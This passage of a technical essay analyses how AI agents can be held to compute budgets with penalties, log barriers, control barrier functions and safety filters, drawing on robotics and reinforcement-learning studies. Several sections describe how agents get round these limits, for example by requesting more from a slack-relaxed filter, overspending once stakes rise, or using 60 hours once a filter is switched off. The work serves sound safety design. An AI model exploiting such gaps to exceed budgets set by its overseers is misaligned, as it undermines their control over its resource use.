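As with a penalty, a job that the agent can't cancel causes trouble if the meter counts its usage only as it runs, because by the time h falls the job has already started and the filter can't block it. Control theorists have the same problem with a car, where the accelerator changes the speed immediately but the distance to the next car only later. They add a second condition on a combination of h and its rate of change. With a budget, it is simpler to subtract the job's full usage at launch.

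This also avoids a timing problem that Panja (2024) warns about in *Survey Paper on Control Barrier Functions*. The continuous rule has to hold at every instant, but software checks it at intervals. If an agent starts at the permitted rate of 10 GPU-hours per hour and keeps that rate until the next check 12 hours later, it will have used 120 GPU-hours.

Finally, the filter needs a usable model of consumption, since it compares predicted values of h. Robust versions allow for prediction errors, and others learn the model or h itself from data.

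### Slack brings the stakes back

When a filter enforces several limits, there may be no action that meets all of them, as Panja also points out. Suppose 15 hours are left with no reserve, so the CBF rule allows 1.5 hours in this step. If another rule requires the agent to back up its work in the same step, which takes 2 hours, the program has no solution and the filter returns no action.

One way out is to add a slack variable δ, which lets the agent break a limit by δ at a price of ρδ². Applied to the budget rule, this gives

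h(k+1) ≥ 0.9·h(k) − δ.

If the program also counts task value at s per hour, one more hour of slack gains s and adds 2ρδ to the price. The agent therefore breaks the rule by

δ = s/(2ρ).

With ρ = 5, it takes an extra 0.1 hours per step at s = 1, an extra hour at s = 10 and an extra 10 hours at s = 100. This penalty is quadratic, and it fails in the same way as the quadratic penalty on the budget did.

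The violations also add up. If the program handles one step at a time, the agent at s = 10 goes over on step 23 and levels off about 10 hours over budget. At s = 100, it goes over budget on step 7 and reaches the cluster's 150-hour limit on step 14.

A filter based only on the distance from the agent's proposal has no s in its formula, but the agent can still get around the rule by asking for more. If the rule permits 10 hours and the penalty is the same as before, a request for 21 hours gets 11, and a request for 120 gets 20.

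Ames and colleagues instead use a program that combines a CBF with a condition that steers the system to its goal, and they put the slack only in the goal condition. The safety rule then holds exactly, even if the system makes less progress on its task. The GPU designer can do the same by relaxing the backup rule or, better, by including the resources the backup uses in h so that the two rules don't conflict.

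### Robots that protect their batteries

The closest existing systems to an agent with a compute budget are robots that have to recharge before their batteries run out. Notomista and Egerstedt (2019), in *Persistification of Robotic Tasks*, kept a robot's battery level E between a minimum and a full charge with

h = (E_full − E)(E − E_min),

which is positive only between the two levels. The robot follows its ordinary task controller while it has enough energy, and as the battery runs low the filter steers it towards places where it can charge. Because driving changes the robot's position first and its battery level later, they use the two-stage condition for delayed effects. They also model the battery as if the motors always drew maximum power, so the real battery should drain more slowly than the model predicts.

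In a simulation, one robot explored an area while patches of sunlight moved around it, and its battery stayed within the limits. In a physical test, seven small robots spread out to monitor an area of 4.5 by 3.5 metres with wireless chargers along one edge. Their measured battery levels also stayed within the limits. The robots covered the area less well than robots with unlimited energy would have, since some were always leaving to charge.

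The filter accounts for only the current moment, so on its own it can't schedule charging. Notomista and Egerstedt therefore added a goal of charging fully before leaving, and applied the slack only to that goal. With this addition, the simulated robot visited the chargers less often and deviated less from its task overall.

Fouad, Varadharajan and Beltrame (2023), in *Energy Sufficiency in Unknown Environments via Control Barrier Functions*, include the trip home in h. In simplified form,

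h = energy budget − energy used − energy needed to reach the charger.

They calculate the last term by multiplying the length of the known route home by the energy needed per metre at a chosen speed. As h approaches zero, a target point starts to slide along that route, and the robot follows the point. The robot's map changes as it explores, so its planner keeps proposing new routes home. The software accepts a new route only if it satisfies the energy rule. Otherwise, the robot keeps its old route and extends it by the distance it has just travelled.

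They compared this method with the standard practice in commercial robots, which is to turn back when the battery reaches a fixed percentage. A simulated robot explored three mazes, each 30 metres square, on a budget of 12 kilojoules, with 50 runs per case. At a return speed of 0.1 metres per second, robots that turned back at 30% covered a median of 268 square metres, compared with 204 for the CBF robots, but they broke the energy budget in most runs. At 0.5 metres per second, the CBF robots covered 5% more than those that turned back at 50% and 20% more than those that turned back at 60%. Robots that turned back at 30% covered about 10% more than the CBF robots, but again broke the budget in many runs.

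A fixed percentage is too cautious when the charger is close and too risky when it is far away. With the CBF, the energy left on arrival was consistently close to zero. A real rover tested in a set of corridors also used almost exactly its budget of 7 kilojoules by the time it returned. Fouad and colleagues wanted this because unused energy means less exploration. But their h therefore contains no reserve, so a designer who wants one has to subtract it from the budget.

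The method tolerates some error in the power model. If the robot draws more power than expected, it drives home faster. But if the error is too large, no steady speed satisfies the equations and the controller becomes unstable. Planning a slower return speed increases the error the method can tolerate.

For the GPU agent, the equivalent of the rover's trip home is stopping cleanly, and how long that takes depends on what the agent has started. Suppose 30 hours are left and saving everything would take 2 hours, so h is 28. The agent considers opening a second line of experiments that uses almost none of the budget to start but would add 6 hours to the time needed to stop. That would reduce h to 22, and the 10% rule requires at least 25.2, so the filter blocks it. A rule to stop when 10 hours remain would allow it, and would keep allowing new experiments even if winding them all down came to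 take more than 10 hours. The agent should also always have a workable stopping plan, as the rover always has a route home, and replace it only with another that fits the budget.

### Potential fields, the penalty-like alternative

Before CBFs, roboticists commonly used artificial potential fields to avoid obstacles. The goal attracts the robot, and each obstacle repels it with a force that grows without bound as the robot nears the obstacle's edge. The robot moves according to the sum of these forces, much as an agent with a barrier penalty adds up task value and penalty.

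It also has the same weakness. If the goal lies directly behind an obstacle, the robot stops where the attraction to the goal balances the repulsion from the obstacle. In the original version of the method, the repulsion close to the obstacle grows roughly with the inverse cube of the distance, so making the attraction 1,000 times stronger brings the robot about ten times closer.

Singletary, Klingebiel and colleagues (2020) compared the two methods in *Comparative Analysis of Control Barrier Functions and Artificial Potential Fields for Obstacle Avoidance*. In a simple simulation, a robot had to pass two obstacles to reach its goal. The potential field worked when the repulsion extended to 1 metre or 0.25 metres, but the robot got stuck at 0.5 metres and oscillated at 0.1. With a CBF filter, the robot reached the goal without oscillating at every setting they tried.

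They then flew a small drone through five courses, including doorways 1 metre and 0.7 metres wide and a wall it could not pass. They tuned the potential field in simulation and left the CBF at its default setting. With the potential field, the real drone oscillated far more than in simulation and failed to get through the narrow doorway, but it succeeded with the CBF. The potential field used a repulsive force that stays finite at the obstacle, because the original kind can behave badly on real hardware. The drone tests therefore compare the CBF with a finite penalty rather than a true barrier.

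In another flight, a pilot deliberately steered the drone towards obstacles and the filter kept it from crashing. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a high-stakes case, because the pilot's commands kept pushing the drone towards the limit. In simulation, however, the filter's most permissive setting let a robot come too close to an obstacle when the robot could control only its acceleration but the filter was designed for one that could set its velocity directly.

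Singletary and colleagues also prove that any repulsive field U of this kind can be turned into a CBF for a robot that controls its velocity directly:

h = 1/(1 + U) − δ,

where δ is now a small constant. The same formula works on a penalty. For the inverse barrier 100/m with δ = 0.05, h is zero when the penalty reaches 19 units, with about 5.3 hours left. As a penalty, the inverse barrier let the agent's margin shrink to 0.32 hours at s = 1,000. As a CBF, it keeps at least 5.3 hours unspent at any stakes, because the filter forbids every state where the penalty would exceed 19 instead of charging for it.

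In *A Comparative Study of Artificial Potential Fields and Safety Filters*, Li and Sun (2024) work in the other direction, deriving the potential-field controller from a CBF filter. The attractive field supplies the proposed velocity, and the repulsive field serves as a reciprocal barrier with a tightened condition. They conclude that the two controllers are identical if the filter is active everywhere within the obstacle's zone of influence.

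Their algebra needs a correction, however. When a robot heads straight for an obstacle, their condition makes it back away at a speed set by the repulsion alone, whereas in a potential field the speed is set by the repulsion minus the attraction. To reproduce the potential field exactly, the filter's condition has to be looser by the strength of the attraction.

For a budget, this means a penalty acts like a filter whose limit depends on the stakes, s. If an agent's spending rate equals the slope of its score under the log barrier, that rate is s − μ/m with m hours left. With μ = 10 and m = 5, the agent stops at s = 1 but spends at a rate of 8 at s = 10. The CBF rule with α(h) = 0.1h and no reserve caps the rate at 0.5 in both cases.

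### When the agent is already into its reserve

An ordinary CBF has a single boundary, so it doesn't distinguish an agent that has used an hour of its reserve from one that has used nearly all of it. Moon, Orosz and Fathy (2026), in *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control*, propose a rule with two boundaries, one where danger begins and another where catastrophe does. They rescale h to be 0 at the first boundary and −1 at the second, and require

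dh/dt ≥ −γh/(h + 1),

where γ is a positive constant. Near h = 0 this is almost the ordinary rule. As h approaches −1, the denominator approaches zero and the required recovery grows without bound, as it would with a reciprocal barrier. Moon and colleagues prove that a system that starts in the safe region stays there, and that one that starts between the boundaries never reaches the second and returns towards the first.

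In one simulation, an object moved towards a wall at 25 metres per second and was supposed to stay 2 metres away. Under the standard rule for delayed effects, it crashed whether it started 4 metres or 1 metre from the wall, even though the simulation put no limit on braking. The new rule prevented both crashes, but only with accelerations that no real vehicle could produce.

This limitation arises sooner with a budget. Suppose the first boundary is at 20 hours left, the second is at zero, and γ = 0.1 per step. With 17 hours left, the agent would have to recover about 0.35 hours in the next step, and with 1 hour left it would have to recover 38. It can recover hours only by cancelling jobs whose hours the filter has already counted. For example, cancelling a queued 4-hour job would take it from 17 hours to 21.

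The rule is also stricter when plenty of time is left. With 100 hours remaining, it allows about 1.6 hours in the first step, while the ordinary rule with the same reserve allows 8. The two boundaries are still sensible for a budget, but a designer could implement them more simply by allowing ordinary work until 20 hours remain and only saving and stopping after that.

### What filtering costs

Keeping a reserve reduces task value under any method. A filter can add to this loss because it chooses the permitted action nearest to the agent's proposal rather than the best permitted action. Suppose the rule permits 10 hours and the agent proposes a 15-hour job that is worth 150 units only if it finishes. The filter cuts the job to 10 hours, which produces no value, even though the agent could have done an 8-hour job worth 60 units.

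An agent that takes the filter into account doesn't have this problem. Every action that gets through the filter obeys the rule, so the agent can't do better than the best policy that follows the rule. It can do as well as that policy by adopting it, because the filter leaves that policy's actions unchanged. The filter then adds no loss beyond that of the rule itself. This argument assumes that the agent knows the rule and its remaining budget and can find the best policy, which is a demanding assumption for an agent that first encounters the filter after training.

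The rule may be stricter than safety requires. Ames and colleagues show that, under reasonable conditions, if some controller can keep a system in the safe set, then h is a valid CBF for some choice of α, but a particular α can still exclude good plans. Two 50-hour jobs exactly fit a 100-hour budget, but the 10% rule allows neither. With a 20-hour reserve, it forbids even a single 10-hour job at the start.

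If the filter counts all of a job's hours at launch and the estimates are right, the designer can allow 100% of h per step. The agent may then start any job that leaves the reserve intact. A smaller fraction is useful when the estimates may be wrong. Under the 10% rule, one job can use up to ten times its estimated hours without using any of the reserve. A job estimated to use all 80 available hours, which the 100% rule allows, will use the whole reserve if it takes 25% longer than estimated.

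## Training agents with penalties that steepen near the budget

So far we have assumed that the agent knows its penalty formula and goes straight to the best stopping point. Real agents learn from practice runs, and training changes their behaviour in small steps towards whatever scored well. The designer has to estimate from a limited number of runs how much of the budget the current policy uses. Both the steps and the estimates can be badly wrong near a limit.

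### Log barriers in policy training

Liu and colleagues brought the log barrier into reinforcement learning in 2019 with IPO (Interior-point Policy Optimization), and they knew of no earlier attempt. Each round of training goes like this:

1. Run the current policy many times and record the reward and cost of each run.
2. Average the costs and subtract the result from the limit, which gives an estimated margin.
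3. Add (1/t)·ln(margin) to the objective. The number 1/t is the barrier strength, μ.
4. Change the policy a little in the direction that raises the total, then repeat.

If 20 practice runs of the GPU agent use 85 hours on average, the estimated margin is 15 hours, and the barrier penalty rises at a rate of μ/15 per extra hour. IPO builds on PPO, a standard training algorithm that discourages large changes in the probability of any action. This limits how far one update can move the policy, but it doesn't directly limit how much the agent's GPU use can rise.

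Liu and colleagues tested IPO on simulated robots, including one that collects apples while avoiding bombs. Averaged over ten training runs per task, IPO earned more reward and kept the constrained quantity lower than CPO, an earlier method that computes each update to respect the limit. A method using a Lagrange multiplier did as well as IPO on the apple task, but its results varied more during training and depended heavily on the multiplier's starting value.

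For a designer who wants a margin, the most interesting result came from relaxing the limit in the apple game to an average of one bomb per play. CPO drifted up to the limit of about 1 bomb, while IPO collected about 0.25 and earned almost the same reward as the corresponding method with no limit. The barrier left about three quarters of the allowance unused, but bombs are worth nothing to the robot, so in the terms of the running example, the stakes near the limit were close to zero.

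Their advice on setting t changes the barrier's strength in the wrong direction for a designer whose tasks vary in stakes. They usually start with t equal to the highest total reward in the task and adjust it from there. A task worth ten times as much would then start with a barrier a tenth as strong. The agent stops with a margin of μ/s, so with μ a tenth as large and s ten times as large, the margin would shrink to a hundredth of its size.

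The logarithm is also undefined for a policy that starts over the limit. The published algorithm doesn't require the initial policy to be within the limit, although a random policy in the apple game collects about 0.8 bombs, above the original limit of 0.1. The GPU agent is easy to start within budget, because a policy that does almost nothing uses so little.

### How IPO compares in 2026

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) compared twelve training methods on nine simulated robot tasks, each with a limit of 25 on average cost. Each method trained for 10 million steps per task, with five random seeds. The table shows the reward and cost for four of the methods on PointGoal, a navigation task.

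| Method | What discourages cost | Tasks within the limit | Reward on PointGoal | Cost on PointGoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSPO | Lagrange multiplier plus an extra correction after a violation | 9 of 9 | 23.79 | 23.7 |
| EPO | Penalty that starts at the limit | 8 of 9 | 20.19 | 24.6 |
| PPO-Lag | Lagrange multiplier | 5 of 9 | 21.78 | 22.0 |
| IPO | Log barrier | 1 of 9 | 23.35 | 27.5 |

IPO had the worst record of these four methods, even though in theory a log barrier never lets the agent cross the limit. Some of its violations were small, such as a cost of 25.6 on the Swimmer task, but its cost reached 34.7 on CarButton. EPO, whose penalty is zero everywhere inside the limit, did far better. A policy trained in finite steps on noisy estimates can end up over the limit, and the barrier formula then gives no direction for getting back under it.

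The comparison is a little unfair to IPO because IPO used one barrier setting for all nine tasks, whereas CSPO used one setting for the walking and swimming tasks and another for navigation. IPO can do better with careful tuning. Ni and Kamgarpour (2025) report in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* that IPO stayed within its limits throughout training in a small grid world after they tuned its step size by hand.

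CSPO's correction depends on the slope of the cost as well as the size of the violation, so it is gentler where a small change in the policy has a large effect on cost. Suppose the GPU agent averages 20 hours over budget, and moving its parameters one unit in the best direction would save 40 hours. Half a unit would then fix the violation. Because the estimates are noisy, CSPO aims to remove only a set fraction of the violation at each update. The fraction was 0.3 in the navigation tasks, which here would mean moving 0.15 units to save 6 hours.

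The correction is zero inside the limit, so it gives the agent no reason to keep a reserve. It also applies only after a violation has happened. On PointGoal, Belouadah and colleagues counted about 66 violations per training run for CSPO, each lasting about three rounds of training, compared with 112 violations of about seven rounds for PPO-Lag. These violations are harmless in a simulator, but an agent that trains on a real cluster would use more resources than its budget allows.

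### One over the margin

Training follows the slope of the objective. The slope of the log barrier is μ divided by the margin, so it changes greatly over the last few hours of the budget, and a step size that works well at one distance from the limit can fail badly at another.

Suppose training adjusts the GPU agent's average consumption directly, by 0.1 hours for each unit of slope, with μ = 10. With 10 hours left, the slope is s − 1. At s = 10, the next update adds a reasonable 0.9 hours. At s = 200, it adds 19.9 hours and puts the average 9.9 hours over budget. The infinite penalty at the limit doesn't prevent this, because the update depends only on the slope at the current average. When the stakes are high, a learning agent can therefore exceed a limit that a perfect optimiser would never cross.

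Errors in the other direction are just as large. At s = 1 with 36 seconds left, the slope is −999, so the update cuts average consumption by 99.9 hours and the agent then does almost no work.

*Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Usmanova et al., 2022) deals with this through an algorithm, LB-SGD, that chooses a new step size at every update. It limits each step so that the margin shrinks by at most half. With 10 hours left, one update can raise average consumption by at most 5 hours, however much is at stake. This is like a control barrier function with a 50% allowance, except that it restricts changes to the policy rather than consumption within a run.

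The algorithm calculates the permitted step from three quantities:

- a cautious estimate of the current margin, which subtracts an allowance for noise;
- how fast the cost rises in the direction of the step;
- a known bound on how quickly that rate can itself change.

The rule keeps the policy from crossing the limit, but not from getting very close. If the policy starts with 100 hours left at s = 1,000, ten halvings leave about 6 minutes. Usmanova and colleagues prove a minimum distance, equal to the barrier strength times a constant that gets smaller as the objective gets steeper. In the running example, this distance is about μ/(24s) for stakes of at least 1, which is 1.5 seconds when μ = 10 and s = 1,000. The margin is inversely proportional to the stakes, as it is with the exact optimiser.

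### The number of practice runs

The designer also has to estimate the margin before dividing by it. Suppose the agent's consumption per run has a standard deviation of 10 hours, and each update uses 25 runs. The estimated average then has a typical error of 2 hours. If the true margin is 10 hours, the estimate will usually be between 8 and 12, and the barrier's penalty per hour will be between 0.83 and 1.25 instead of 1. If the true margin is 2 hours, the same error could put the penalty per hour anywhere from 2.5 to infinity, and in about one batch in six the estimated average will be over budget.

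More runs reduce the error, but slowly. With n runs, the estimated margin is off by about σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation. A small error in m changes μ/m by that error times μ/m², so the charge per hour is off by about

μσ/(m²√n).

Keeping this below a fixed ε takes n = μ²σ²/(m⁴ε²) runs. Halving the margin multiplies the number of runs needed by 16. Ni and Kamgarpour prove a bound with the same fourth power for the whole gradient of a log-barrier objective in a constrained Markov decision process.

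| Average margin | Runs for an error of 0.1 units per hour | Runs for an error of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 100 | 100 |
| 5 hours | 1,600 | 400 |
| 1 hour | 1 million | 10,000 |
| 6 minutes | 10 billion | 1 million |

The requirement in the last column is looser because it allows a larger error when the charge is larger. That is often accurate enough when the stakes are high, since the value of an hour is large then too. Even so, 10,000 runs at 99 hours each would use 990,000 GPU-hours for a single update. Ni and Kamgarpour's bound gives a sufficient number of runs, and they leave open whether a better method would need fewer.

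Moving the barrier's wall from 100 hours to 95 doesn't reduce the number of runs, because that number depends on the agent's distance from the wall. But an estimate that is off by an hour then uses some of the five-hour reserve instead of exceeding the budget. Raising μ does reduce the number of runs, because the agent stops further from the wall, but it also discourages low-stakes work.

In their experiments, Usmanova and colleagues set a floor on the estimated margin because noise can make it tiny or negative. This makes the barrier behave somewhat like a relaxed one. With μ = 10 and a floor of 0.1 hours, the penalty can rise by at most 100 units per extra hour used. If an extra hour adds more than that to the reward, the barrier no longer pushes the policy back, and only the limit on step size slows it down.

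### What the guarantees cover

Usmanova and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer can choose, every policy that LB-SGD tries during training satisfies the limit. They assume that training starts from a known policy with some margin, that the objective and resource use change smoothly with known bounds, and that the noise rarely produces extreme values. They also assume that near the limit there is always some change to the policy that increases the margin. This last assumption can fail when there are several limits, for example if the only way to save money is to use more GPU-hours and both budgets are nearly exhausted. Ni and Kamgarpour give an example where it fails and the margin becomes exponentially small as the designer lowers μ.

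In general, LB-SGD may settle on a policy that small changes can't improve but that is far from the best. For reinforcement learning, Ni and Kamgarpour prove that the final policy comes close to the best one within the limit if the policy keeps exploring enough and the family of policies it can represent is rich enough. The number of samples needed grows roughly as 1/ε⁶, where ε is the remaining gap in reward. A comparable method that satisfies the limit only on average over the whole of training needs about 1/ε⁴. Getting ten times closer to the best reward therefore takes about a million times as many samples with LB-SGD and about 10,000 times as many with the other method.

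As with IPO, the limit applies only to average usage. An agent that averages 90 GPU-hours with a standard deviation of 10 satisfies a 100-hour limit, even though it exceeds 100 hours in about 16% of runs if its usage is normally distributed.

Usmanova and colleagues also tested LB-SGD where several of its assumptions don't hold. Three kinds of simulated robot had to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles, using images from their own viewpoint and a policy with about 588,000 parameters. They first trained with a large goal area, which made the task easier and gave them a safe starting policy, and then moved to a smaller one. Robots trained with LB-SGD stayed within the cost limit after the switch, but costs rose sharply for those trained with an augmented Lagrangian (a multiplier method with an added quadratic penalty) while the multiplier adjusted to the new task. The LB-SGD robots ended up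 slightly worse at reaching the goal because caution had limited their exploration.

This supports using a barrier when tasks change during training, because the penalty responds to the current margin and doesn't have to be relearned. However, the second task was harder than the first but not more valuable, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when a task suddenly becomes more valuable.

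### Budget rewards for language-model agents

The October 2026 study by Lamb and colleagues, at Apple and the University of Oxford, is the closest test of these ideas on agents like the one in the running example. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld, with budgets in tokens, calls to other software or steps, and on BabyAI, a grid world described in text, with budgets in turns. They trained a separate agent for each combination of environment and resource, using a range of budgets. Within each setting, they compared eleven training objectives using the same training algorithm, prompts, budgets and random seed.

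Success is again worth 1 and failure 0. Five of the objectives show the range of penalties they tried:

- **Gate** gives zero to any run that goes over budget.
- **Gate-Neg** gives −1 to any run that goes over budget, whether or not it succeeded.
- **Sigmoid-Gate** leaves runs within the budget alone and subtracts a penalty that follows an S-shaped curve as the overspend grows.
- **Linear-Mag** subtracts a penalty that grows in a straight line past the budget. It is the version of DAPO's length penalty described earlier.
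- **Dual** adds a step to a straight line. The step is a learned price that rises when the agent often breaks that particular budget, and the line depends on how far the current run went over. Each part can subtract at most 0.5.

The researchers measured agents' success within the budget and their "natural compliance", meaning how often they kept to the budget when nothing forced them to. No training objective was best on every measure. On success, Dual had the smallest average gap to the best method at each budget, while Sigmoid-Gate most often came first at an individual budget. Gate-Neg generally had the best natural compliance.

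A simple calculation may explain why Gate-Neg is better for compliance than Gate. Suppose an agent can stop now and fail, for a score of 0, or carry on with a probability p of succeeding within the budget and otherwise go over. Gate scores going over as 0, so carrying on scores p on average and is worthwhile whenever the agent has any chance of success. Gate-Neg scores going over as −1, which lowers the average to p − (1 − p), so the agent should carry on only if p is above 50%. Gate-Neg therefore trains agents to give up on tasks they are unlikely to finish within the budget, which improves compliance but may lead to fewer successes.

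Once an agent has gone over budget, neither reward gives it a reason to stop, because its score is the same at one step over as at a hundred. The lump-sum charge in the first GPU example has the same weakness. With Dual and Sigmoid-Gate, the score keeps falling as the overrun grows.

Linear-Mag applies a very small penalty to a small overrun, so an agent may learn to finish the task slightly late. This counts as a failure when the measure is success within the budget.

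Agents trained with the better objectives also adapted to budgets they had not trained on. With step budgets, the gains carried over to a harder set of AppWorld tasks and to ASTRA, a benchmark not used in training. Each setting was run with only one random seed, so small differences between the objectives are weak evidence that one is better than another.

### What this implies for barriers

None of the eleven objectives goes to infinity at the budget, so the study can't show whether a barrier would have done better or worse. It does show that agents can learn to respect a stated budget without a barrier, as the theory of finite penalties predicts when no task is worth more than 1.

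The study also offers weak evidence against starting the penalty early. Two of the objectives penalize resource use before the budget runs out, as a barrier does, but neither ranked first on any of the three main measures. Dual, Sigmoid-Gate and Gate-Neg do not penalize runs that stay within the budget. However, the study rewards agents for using the budget well and gives them no credit for keeping a healthy reserve.

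A log barrier would fit this setting awkwardly. With a budget of 36 steps, an agent that finishes on step 36 has stayed within its budget, but the barrier would give it a score of minus infinity. At a strength of 0.1, with the margin measured as a share of the budget, finishing on step 35 would lower the score by about 0.36, more than a third of the value of success. A designer would have to move the point where the penalty becomes infinite slightly past the real budget. The designer would also have to cap the penalty, because training compares each run with the average of its group, and one infinite score would make that average unusable. Large finite scores cause trouble too. With both changes, the barrier would look much like Sigmoid-Gate with an earlier start.

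### What model developers use

Recent language models mostly learn to limit their length and effort from simple penalties. Lamb and colleagues cite models trained with penalties that grow linearly, either past a limit, as in DAPO, or from the first action. They took Gate-Neg from Moonshot's Kimi K3 model. They say Moonshot used a step penalty to train a separate expert model for each level of effort, then trained a single model to reproduce the experts' behavior.

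A third approach is truncation, which cuts off any answer at a fixed length and gives it zero reward. Researchers at NVIDIA made the case for it in 2025. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, argue that truncation's poor reputation comes from faults in the training algorithm around it. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a model that reasons at length before answering mathematics questions, and found three such faults:

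- Cutting answers off makes rewards noisier. GRPO, the usual training method, divides each score by the spread of scores for the same question, which distorts the comparison when that spread is unreliable. Using the spread across the whole batch of questions improved accuracy by about 3% at the same length.
- The model's answers became too uniform. The algorithm was ignoring updates to about 1% of tokens, many of them words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" that begin a new line of reasoning. Allowing larger increases in the probability of rare tokens fixed this.
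- At the start of training, all 16 attempts scored zero on nearly half the questions, mostly because all of them were too long. Later, all 16 succeeded on about 40% of questions. Neither group teaches the model anything about which attempts are better, so they discarded such questions and drew new ones.

With all three fixes, answers became more than 70% shorter with no loss of accuracy. Under the same training recipe, more elaborate length penalties let the designer choose a different balance between accuracy and length, but didn't improve the best available combinations of the two.

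The third fault shows that a wide margin below the limit can come from a training problem. Before the fix, the model settled at about 2,000 tokens with a limit of 4,000 because it had learned too much from easy questions, and it was failing hard ones that it had room to solve.

Lamb and colleagues held the training algorithm fixed and found that the penalty's shape did matter. Their algorithm, a variant of GRPO, already leaves out the division that the NVIDIA team blames for the first fault, so that fault can't explain the differences they saw. Both results may be right. An agent that spreads a budget over many turns has more decisions to learn than a model that writes a single answer, and it may benefit more from a penalty that distinguishes a small overrun from a large one. Lamb and colleagues also point out that an agent can still learn how to solve a task from runs that go over budget,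 and truncation discards that information.

In the GPU example, a straight line is a fixed penalty per hour, a step is a single lump-sum penalty, and truncation is a hard cap on hours during training. All three work here because every answer is worth the same. Only a penalty that applies from the first action gives the agent a reason to leave part of the budget unused, and that reason disappears once another hour is worth more than the penalty for using it.

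### Training with a safety filter

A designer who plans to use a safety filter can also run it during training, so that the agent practises under the rule it will face later. But the agent won't learn to stay within the rule from the filter alone.

With 60 hours left, the 10% rule from the previous section cuts a request for 15 hours to 6. A request for 60 hours is also cut to 6 and earns the same score. Training therefore doesn't favour requesting 6 hours over requesting 60, and the agent may request 60 if the filter is ever switched off.

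The designer could instead penalize the agent for each hour it requests beyond what the rule allows, for example by 10 units. Without a filter in training, the agent breaks the rule whenever an hour is worth more than 10 units. With both the penalty and the filter, the agent gets no extra hours by requesting them but still loses 10 units for each, so its best request is 6 hours however much an hour is worth.

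The table shows what each kind of training would produce at s = 25 if the agent learns the best policy for its training conditions and keeps following it afterwards.

| Trained with | Hours used with the filter on | Hours used with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Charge only | 6 | 60 |
| Filter only | 6 | Anywhere from 6 to 60 |
| Filter and charge | 6 | 6 |

The last entry, where the combination seems to build the rule into the agent and make the filter unnecessary, depends on habit. With the filter off, a request for 60 hours brings 60 hours, and at s = 25 that is worth more than the charge. An agent that keeps learning after deployment, or that works out the consequences of its actions each time, would discover this. Such an agent loses nothing if the filter stays on while it follows the rule, and the filter stops it when it doesn't.

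## Learned value estimates close to the limit

The training methods described so far score whole runs. Many agents also learn a critic, a network that estimates the future reward from a given state or action, so they can judge an action before the run finishes. But the agent then responds to the estimated penalty instead of the real one, and the two can differ a lot near a limit.

A critic learns mostly from its own later predictions. After each step, the training algorithm compares the critic's estimate for the previous state with a target,

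target = reward for the step + γ × estimate for the next state,

and adjusts the network to reduce the square of the difference. Suppose the GPU agent has 40 hours left at s = 1, under the log barrier with μ = 10 and no discounting (γ = 1). One more hour earns 1 unit and adds 0.25 to the penalty, so the reward is 0.75. If the critic values 39 remaining hours at 15.4 units, the target for 40 hours is about 16, and an estimate of 14 moves up towards it. Information about the limit travels back in the same way, one step at a time, from the few runs that come close to it.

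### How a barrier strains the estimate

An infinite penalty breaks this procedure. A target of minus infinity gives an infinite error, which makes the update unusable, and the formula passes the infinity back to earlier states. *Robust Learning-based Predictive Control for Discrete-time Nonlinear Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2019), which adds log barriers to the costs a critic learns, points out that a finite value means the system stays inside its limits. This holds only for the exact value, because a network's estimate is finite even where the true value is minus infinity.

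Large finite penalties also make value estimates harder to learn. If a job is worth 90 units in 999 runs out of 1,000 and −10,000 in the remaining one, its average value is 79.9. If the critic is off by about 10 units on the other runs, the bad run contributes 99.9% of the total squared error. About nine in ten batches of 100 runs contain no bad run and pull the estimate towards 90, while a batch with one bad run pulls it towards −11.

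Permitting less risk makes the targets larger and rarer. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* charges a run that breaks its budget λ for every unit it consumed. It proves that the probability of an overrun is at most α if

λ ≥ (best value with no limit − best value if no run may go over)/(α × B).

For the GPU agent at s = 1, those best values are 150 and 100. Keeping the risk at 0.1% therefore requires λ = 500, and a run that goes just over budget loses about 50,000 units. The critic must learn about that loss from at most one run in a thousand. The required λ also rises in proportion to s.

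The paper's Safe DQN algorithm trains its critic on squared error and lowers λ to avoid excessive caution. Whenever the recent runs have all stayed within budget, it multiplies λ by 0.95, down to a set minimum. After 45 of these reductions, λ is about a tenth of its original value, unless it reaches the minimum first. An agent that rarely meets a valuable task could face a much weaker penalty by the time it meets one.

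Networks also tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, which can smooth out a barrier's steep rise near the limit. The log barrier's penalty is 46 units with an hour left and 87 with a minute left. A critic that can't distinguish between margins of less than an hour minimises its squared error by predicting their average penalty, which is 56 if all those margins are equally common. Once an agent has entered its last hour, the critic predicts no additional penalty for using the rest of it, so any positive reward is enough to justify doing so. Under the inverse barrier, the average penalty over the last hour is infinite, so the critic's estimate depends on how near the limit the closest training run came.

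A critic can instead spread a sudden penalty into the hours before the limit. Suppose the penalty jumps from 0 to 10,000 units at the limit, but the critic's estimate rises steadily between those values from 2 hours before the limit to 2 hours after it. The estimate then rises by 2,500 units per hour, so an agent with s below 2,500 stops 2 hours early. Nobody chose the size of this apparent reserve, and further training may remove it. More data near the limit would help, but the number of samples needed grows steeply as the margin shrinks, as Ni and Kamgarpour showed for log-barrier gradients.

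### Clipping turns the barrier into a finite penalty

Designers often clip the targets, which means replacing any value beyond a chosen bound with the bound itself. Clipping in effect turns the log barrier back into a lump-sum charge, so the agent goes over budget once s is large enough. If clipping limits the total penalty to 100 units, the agent takes all 150 hours once s reaches about 1.3. With a limit of 1,000 units this happens at about s = 19, and with 10,000 at about s = 198.

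In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) start with an ideal version of the problem, where every step after the budget runs out receives an infinite penalty. For training, they replace this with a finite penalty n. They prove that for any finite n, the best policy needs to know only the current state and the remaining budget. They also prove that as n grows, the best achievable values converge to those under the infinite penalty. The proof concerns exact values and doesn't give an n that is large enough for a particular task.

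The formula checks the budget before each action, so the action that exhausts it still earns its normal reward and the penalty begins on the next step. With 5 hours left, a GPU agent could launch a 40-hour job, collect a reward of 40s and start incurring the penalty n only afterwards. If the run ends with that job, the agent incurs no penalty, even when n is infinite. For runs that end, the designer should therefore base the penalty on the budget left after the action.

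### Choosing the highest estimate

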